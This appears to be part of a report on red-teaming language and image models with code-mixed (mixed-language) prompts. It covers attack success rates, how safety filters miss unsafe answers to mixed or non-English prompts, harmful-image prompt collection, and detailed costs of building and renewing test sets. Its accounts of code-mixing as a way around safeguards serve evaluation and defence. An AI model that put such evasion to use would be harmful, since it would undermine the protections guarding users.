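Automatic reports can include misleading results. In TukaBench, for example, Google's Gemma 4 (31B) gave no unsafe answers to the 343 Swahili–English prompts and deflected fewer than 1% of them. Its unsafe rate was 19.5% in plain Swahili and between 18.7% and 25.7% in the other five mixtures, so a fault in that run is a more likely explanation than perfect safety in one language pair.

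Results may also not carry over between two scripts of the same language. Minionese reports that Llama 3.1's attack success rate for Hindi was 15% in the language's own script and 99% in Latin letters. Many of the answers to the Latin-letter prompts may have been misunderstandings, but Hindi–English tests should still include Hindi in Latin letters.

### Filters around the model

A company can run separate programs, called safety filters, that check what users send to its model or what the model returns. A rate measured through the company's service therefore reflects both the model and any filters. Yoo and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude through official services but tested the open models, including Qwen, directly, so filters may explain part of the gap between Claude and Qwen.

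Mixing languages can affect a product's safety even if the model handles mixed and English prompts alike, because the product's filter may stop fewer unsafe answers to mixed prompts. In a made-up example, a model gives unsafe answers to 10% of both English and mixed requests. The filter stops 90% of the unsafe answers to English requests but only 50% of those to mixed ones. Users then receive unsafe answers to 1% of English requests and 5% of mixed ones. Testing the model without the filter would miss this fivefold difference.

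Filters may be weaker outside English. Ifebi and colleagues used back-translation in their scoring because the WildGuard classifier is less reliable in other languages, and companies' filters could rely on classifiers with the same weakness. In the component-swap study, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned 18 empty answers, two of which Google's service had blocked. Two cases are too few to compare languages, but they show why builders should record blocked answers separately from the model's refusals.

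### Images and speech

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) describes code-mixing as an unstudied attack on text-to-image models. A team led from Google DeepMind worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India, choosing cities outside the usual centres. Students attended workshops on AI safety, then wrote prompts meant to produce harmful images. In total, 524 people submitted 26,139 pairs of a prompt and a harmful image, with 20,553 different prompts.

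These prompts are in the students' everyday language, and many mix a local language with English. They are a good source of realistic mixtures, which CSRT lacks, but they can't be used to measure how well mixing works. Students submitted only pairs in which they saw a failure, so there is no count of harmless results from which to calculate a success rate. The mixed prompts also have no English versions for comparison. If a prompt in Nigerian Pidgin led to a harmful picture, the same idea in standard English might have done so too.

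For each prompt, the interface showed the student 12 images with at most two from any one model, so at least six models had answered the same prompt. If students had labelled all 12, Rastogi and colleagues could have measured prompt transfer by counting how many models failed on each prompt. But students only had to submit the harmful images they noticed, so an image that nobody submitted isn't necessarily safe.

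Tests may also transfer poorly because communities disagree about what is harmful, whichever model is being tested. Some of the project's participants in Nigeria flagged a picture of a cat's eye, generated from a Pidgin prompt, because they associate cats with witchcraft. Someone labelling the same picture in London would probably call it harmless. A test that moves from one community to another may therefore need new labels as well as new prompts, and a filter trained on one community's idea of harm will miss content that another community considers harmful.

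Some voice assistants turn speech into text before passing it to the model, and software that expects English may write down the wrong word when the speaker switches languages. In "How do I bake pan at home sin horno?", it could take "pan", the Spanish for bread, as the English word for a cooking dish, and turn "sin horno" ("without an oven") into something meaningless. The model would then receive a garbled question and deflect. Other assistants process the sound directly, so their safeguards have to work on speech that differs in accent as well as language. Results from written prompts don't establish how either kind behaves. Testing spoken mixtures therefore requires recordings of bilingual speakers, along with the same sentences in writing, to separate the effect of the languages from the effect of the sound.

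## What a test set costs to build, run and renew

Results often don't carry over from one model or language to another, so evaluators have to rerun a mixed-language test on every new model and sometimes build a new test for another language. How often they can do this depends on the cost, which has six parts. Yoo and colleagues' method automates the first two, translation and mixing.

### A cost formula

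total cost = translation + mixing + checking + running + judging + human audit

Running means sending the prompts to the tested models. In a human audit, people label a sample of the answers to see how often the judge model is wrong. Each term is a number of items multiplied by a price per item:

| Term | Number of items | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Prompts × languages other than English | Prompts, languages |
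| Mixing | Prompts × mixed versions of each | Prompts, and languages if each gets its own version |
| Checking | Mixed prompts × readers needed for each | Prompts, languages |
| Running | Prompts sent × models × repeats | Prompts, models |
| Judging | Answers × judges | Prompts, models |
| Human audit | Answers sampled × people per answer | Languages and models, if each needs its own sample |

Translation is where automation saves the most work. The automatic route of Yoo and colleagues replaces MultiJail's 2,835 hand translations with 315 generations.

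Testing another model adds to the running, judging and audit work but needs no new prompts. The work added by another language depends on the design. CSRT puts all ten languages into one prompt, so an eleventh would add 315 translations but no extra prompts or answers. TukaBench mixes English with one African language at a time, so a seventh language in its mixed part would add 343 translations, 343 mixed prompts to check and 343 answers from every model.

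Costs rise fastest with the number of mixed versions. When Yoo and colleagues varied the set of languages, they used 511 versions of each of 315 English requests, or 160,965 prompts. Two models answered every prompt, giving 321,930 answers, each of which needed a judgement. Including one call to write each prompt, the experiment took about 805,000 model calls.

The formula also has to allow for prompts that fail the checks. In the component-swap study, 190 of 300 harmful requests (63%) passed. At that rate, a builder who wants 315 usable requests would have to pay to translate and check about 500.

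### What people charge

TukaBench is the only one of the five main studies with published pay rates. Akinode and colleagues hired native speakers through Upwork, a website for freelance work, and paid them:

- $0.50 to correct one machine-translated prompt;
- $0.40 to review one mixed prompt and rewrite it if it sounded unnatural;
- $0.20 to label one answer.

The number of items each person handled is also public, so readers can work out the total. In each of seven languages, two translators corrected 693 prompts between them, including 50 that both corrected. In six languages, one bilingual speaker reviewed 343 mixed prompts, and three other people each labelled 250 answers.

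| Work | Items | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting translations | 7 × 693 = 4,851 | $2,425.50 |
| Reviewing mixed prompts | 6 × 343 = 2,058 | $823.20 |
| Labelling answers | 6 × 250 × 3 = 4,500 | $900.00 |
| Total | | $4,148.70 |

This total leaves out the team's own time and the pay of the Nigerian writers of the original prompts, which Akinode and colleagues don't report. The team kept a chat channel and a list of common questions for each language, and reviewed ten items from every batch. Before annotators started, the team warned them about the content and showed them the hardest examples. Adding a language means repeating much of this work. The total also excludes the cost of running the models, some of which Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic covered with credits or awards.

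The rates are low, at $0.50 per prompt. Correcting a translation took four to six minutes, which works out at $5.00 to $7.50 an hour. Prompts that also needed adapting to local places and institutions took seven to ten minutes, or $3.00 to $4.29 an hour. Akinode and colleagues describe the pay as fair and say that it matched what the annotators had quoted. Quotes for Korean or Italian are unlikely to be as low. The annotators were also correcting machine translations, and translating from scratch would presumably take longer.

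### Current model prices

Companies charge for their models by the token, and charge more for the text the model writes (output) than for the text a user sends (input). In October 2026, Anthropic lists Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 and $5. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, gives the prices of the three GPT-5.6 models after cuts in July and August 2026. OpenAI guarantees the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol only until 21 November 2026.

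A worked example can test these five models with 315 English seed prompts. Each seed becomes one prompt that mixes ten languages, English and nine others, as in CSRT. Each model also answers the English originals as a baseline, for a total of 630 prompts. The example assumes 100 input tokens and 800 output tokens per prompt.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of 630 answers |
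|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4.00 | $20.00 | $10.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | $12.00 | $6.17 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $5.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $2.58 |
| Total | | | $24.87 |

For Sonnet 5, for example, 630 × 100 = 63,000 input tokens cost $0.13, and 630 × 800 = 504,000 output tokens cost $5.04.

### One test set at three prices

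The other model calls in the example all use Sonnet 5's prices, which also stand in for those of judges from other companies.

In the fully automatic version, a model translates and mixes each of the 315 prompts, using 300 input and 1,000 output tokens per prompt, for $3.34 in total. Another call compares each mixed prompt with the English original (500 input and 100 output tokens), which adds $0.63. Two judge models then each label all 3,150 answers for a combined $25.20. Each judgement uses 1,500 input tokens, which cover the answer and the judge's instructions, and 100 output tokens.

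**Automatic with a human sample.** Native speakers also check 50 machine translations in each of the nine languages, which costs 450 × $0.50 = $225. Two people label each of 185 answers, the number that Zhou and colleagues audited, which costs 185 × 2 × $0.20 = $74. The mixing still gets only the automatic check.

In the **fully human** version, people make all 2,835 translations at $0.50 each, for $1,417.50. Nine native speakers, one per language, each read every mixed prompt, for a total of 2,835 readings at $0.40 each, or $1,134. Three people then label each of the 3,150 answers, for $1,890.

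| Stage | Automatic | With a human sample | Fully human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | $3 | $3 | $1,418 |
| Mixing and checking | $1 | $226 | $1,134 |
| Running five models | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Judging and audit | $25 | $99 | $1,890 |
| Total | $54 | $353 | $4,466 |
| Total if people earned five times as much | $54 | $1,549 | $22,232 |

In the two automatic columns, the $3 for translation also pays for the mixing. The bottom row is there because TukaBench's rates are so low. At five times those rates, a translator who takes five minutes per prompt would earn $30 an hour, an assumed figure rather than a quoted professional rate.

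The token counts are also assumptions, but even if every answer ran to 4,096 tokens, the limit in the component-swap study, the automatic version would cost less than $200. More expensive models would raise the cost. The discounted price that Anthropic charges for repeated input to Claude Fable 5.1 implies a normal input price of $10 per million tokens, five times Sonnet 5's. If its output price is also five times as high, 630 answers from it would cost about $26, more than the five models in the example combined.

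According to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service pricing overview*, OpenAI's models cost half as much on Azure if the customer can wait up to 24 hours for the answers, which is nearly always possible for a safety test. If every call in the example got that discount, the automatic version would cost about $27.

The human versions also take much longer. At four to six minutes each, 2,835 translations take 189 to 284 hours, or roughly three to four working days for each of nine translators. Recruiting people and answering their questions take more time, and Akinode and colleagues needed about four weeks for their translation work.

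### What automation leaves to pay for

Machine translation cuts the cost of drafting from about $1,418 to $3, but the total falls by only about a third, from $4,466 to $3,052, if the builder keeps the human readers and labellers. The remaining money pays for checking and judging, and reducing it means trusting a model's verdicts or reviewing fewer items.

Almost all the added cost of good controls comes from judging. Using the plain translations as a control requires no drafting, because all nine already exist, but it adds 2,835 prompts and 14,175 answers. This raises the cost of the automatic version from $54 to about $279. The fully human version rises from $4,466 to about $13,083, and labels account for nearly 80% of the new total.

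This explains why researchers who can afford human labels still buy so few. In the component-swap study, two judge models each labelled almost all of about 10,770 answers, producing some 21,500 labels, while the two human annotators produced 370. Akinode and colleagues bought no human labels for answers to their mixed prompts. Three human labels on every mixed answer from the 12 models with complete results would have cost 2,058 × 12 × 3 × $0.20 = $14,818, more than three times what they paid for all the annotation listed above.

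The large experiment by Yoo and colleagues is the extreme case. With similar token counts and every call billed at Sonnet 5's prices, its 805,000 model calls would cost about $4,350 today, a tenth of it for writing the prompts. Having a person label each answer once, at $0.20 per label, would cost $64,386.

#### Low-resource languages

Human checking costs most in the languages where models are weakest, because judge models agree with people less often there and a small audit isn't enough to make their labels trustworthy. Suppose a builder tests five models on 315 prompts in one language, which gives 1,575 answers. For Spanish, an automatic judge and a $74 audit of 185 answers by two people might be enough. If the judge is wrong on about four answers in ten, as GPT-4.1 was in Amharic and Igbo, people have to supply the labels. At the same rate per label, three labels on every answer cost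 $945, nearly 13 times as much as the Spanish audit.

Builders also pay for labels they can't use, such as those for the 36 of 250 Amharic answers on which TukaBench's three annotators all disagreed. Amharic tests also cost more to run because the script takes more tokens.

Sometimes the limit is recruiting annotators or finding time, rather than money. Akinode and colleagues left out the least-resourced African languages partly because they needed to recruit reliable annotators for each language. The missing check of 343 mixed prompts in isiXhosa would have cost only $137, so the obstacle was time.

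Yoo and colleagues noticed that models tend to answer ten-language prompts entirely in English, so any English reader can label the answers. If a prompt is in one other language, or mixes one with English, the model may answer in that language, and then only its speakers can label the answer.

### Tools that automate red-teaming

All these figures leave out the work of setting up the test, such as choosing software, writing code to send the prompts, and sorting the results. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, claim that an AI agent can cut this work from weeks to hours. The user describes what to test in ordinary language, and the agent chooses methods, runs them and writes the report. All three work for Dreadnode, the company that makes the agent, and their evidence is a case study of one model, Meta's Llama Scout, not an independent measurement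 of the labour saved.

Even if the claim is right, the saving is in building the test, which mostly happens once. An agent that assembles a test in an afternoon doesn't reduce the number of Swahili translations that a Swahili speaker should read. It could even increase the human checking needed, because a builder who produces ten times as many prompts has ten times as many answers to check, unless some are left unchecked.

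### Matching the budget to the use

The $54 version is good enough for comparing two versions of the same model. If a developer uses the same prompts and judges for both, faulty translations and many of the judges' mistakes will affect both versions. Running the prompts on two models at Sonnet 5's prices and judging the responses costs about $20. The developer still has to count deflections separately, and 315 prompts are too few to show differences of a few points reliably.

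The cheap version also works for finding weak spots. If the judges flag a quarter of the 1,575 answers to mixed prompts, one person can read the 394 flagged answers for about $79. Each answer this person confirms as harmful is a failure the developer can fix. Finding none would be only weak evidence that the model is safe, because the judges may have passed harmful answers that nobody read.

Comparing models from different companies requires at least the $353 version. A human audit can catch a judge that favours one company's models if it covers enough answers from each. An audit of 185 answers covers 37 from each of the five models, which is enough to reveal a judge that is badly wrong about one model but not one with a modest bias. Auditing 300 answers per model, with two labels per answer, would cost $600.

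None of the three versions can support a claim that a model is safe for speakers of a particular language. Even the $4,466 version uses ten-language sentences. A claim about Swahili speakers needs natural prompts in Swahili and in Swahili mixed with English, and people who read Swahili to label the answers. With TukaBench's rates and 343 prompts, the cost for one language and five models would be:

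| Work | Arithmetic | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting and adapting translations | 343 × $0.50 | $171.50 |
| Reviewing mixed prompts | 343 × $0.40 | $137.20 |
| Labelling answers to the mixed prompts | 343 × 5 × 3 × $0.20 | $1,029.00 |
| Total | | $1,337.70 |

Covering nine languages would cost about $12,000, excluding the cost of writing the English prompts and labeling the English baseline. If pay were five times as high, the total would be about $60,000. That is still a small sum for a company that sells its model in countries where these languages are spoken, but a lot for a university group, which may explain why so many published results rely on automatic labels.

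### Renewing a test set

A published test set becomes less useful once developers can train on it. Yoo and colleagues point out that test builders can extend the dataset Yoo's team made by adding other language combinations or new seed prompts. These two options differ a lot in cost and usefulness.

A new mixture of the same 315 requests costs about $4, including the automatic check. It helps if a model has learned to refuse the exact published sentences, but not much if the model has learned to refuse the underlying requests, because those are the same in every mixture. In that case the builder needs new requests, which people have to write or at least choose. These must then be translated, mixed and checked like the old ones.

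The builder can also keep some prompts unpublished. If a model does much better on the public prompts than on equally difficult private ones, training on the public set is a likely reason. But testing a company's model through its own service sends the private prompts to that company, so they don't stay completely private.

A renewed set may be harder or easier than the old one, which makes trends over time hard to interpret. For instance, if Akinode and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 as their filter with a stronger model next year, the remaining prompts would probably be harder, and unsafe answers could rise because of the filter change alone. Running both sets on the same models at least once would show how much the difficulty changed. In the worked example, that costs about $50 per set, including judging.

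Old models don't always remain available. Grok 3 and Grok 4 were withdrawn while Akinode and colleagues were still testing, so their study has no isiXhosa results for Grok 3 and can't add them. A model can also change while its name stays the same. Zhou and colleagues used the general names for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, and neither company's service reported which exact version had answered, so they tie their results to the date of the test. Every answer is worth saving along with its label, because answers from a withdrawn model can't be collected again. When a better judge comes out, relabelling all 3,150 saved answers costs about $13.

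Model prices are falling, too. Before OpenAI's cuts in July and August 2026, the five-model run in the example would have cost about $34 instead of $25. There is no reason to expect translators' fees to fall in the same way, so human work will probably make up a growing share of the cost of keeping a test current.

Most of the cost of maintaining a test set is for human work. A builder who tests 12 new models in a year at Sonnet 5's prices, with two judges, spends about $123. If the builder also replaces 100 of the 315 requests, having native speakers check all 900 new translations adds $450, and repeating the audit adds $74. The total is about $650 for the year, of which roughly 80% goes to people, even though a model writes every prompt and labels every answer.
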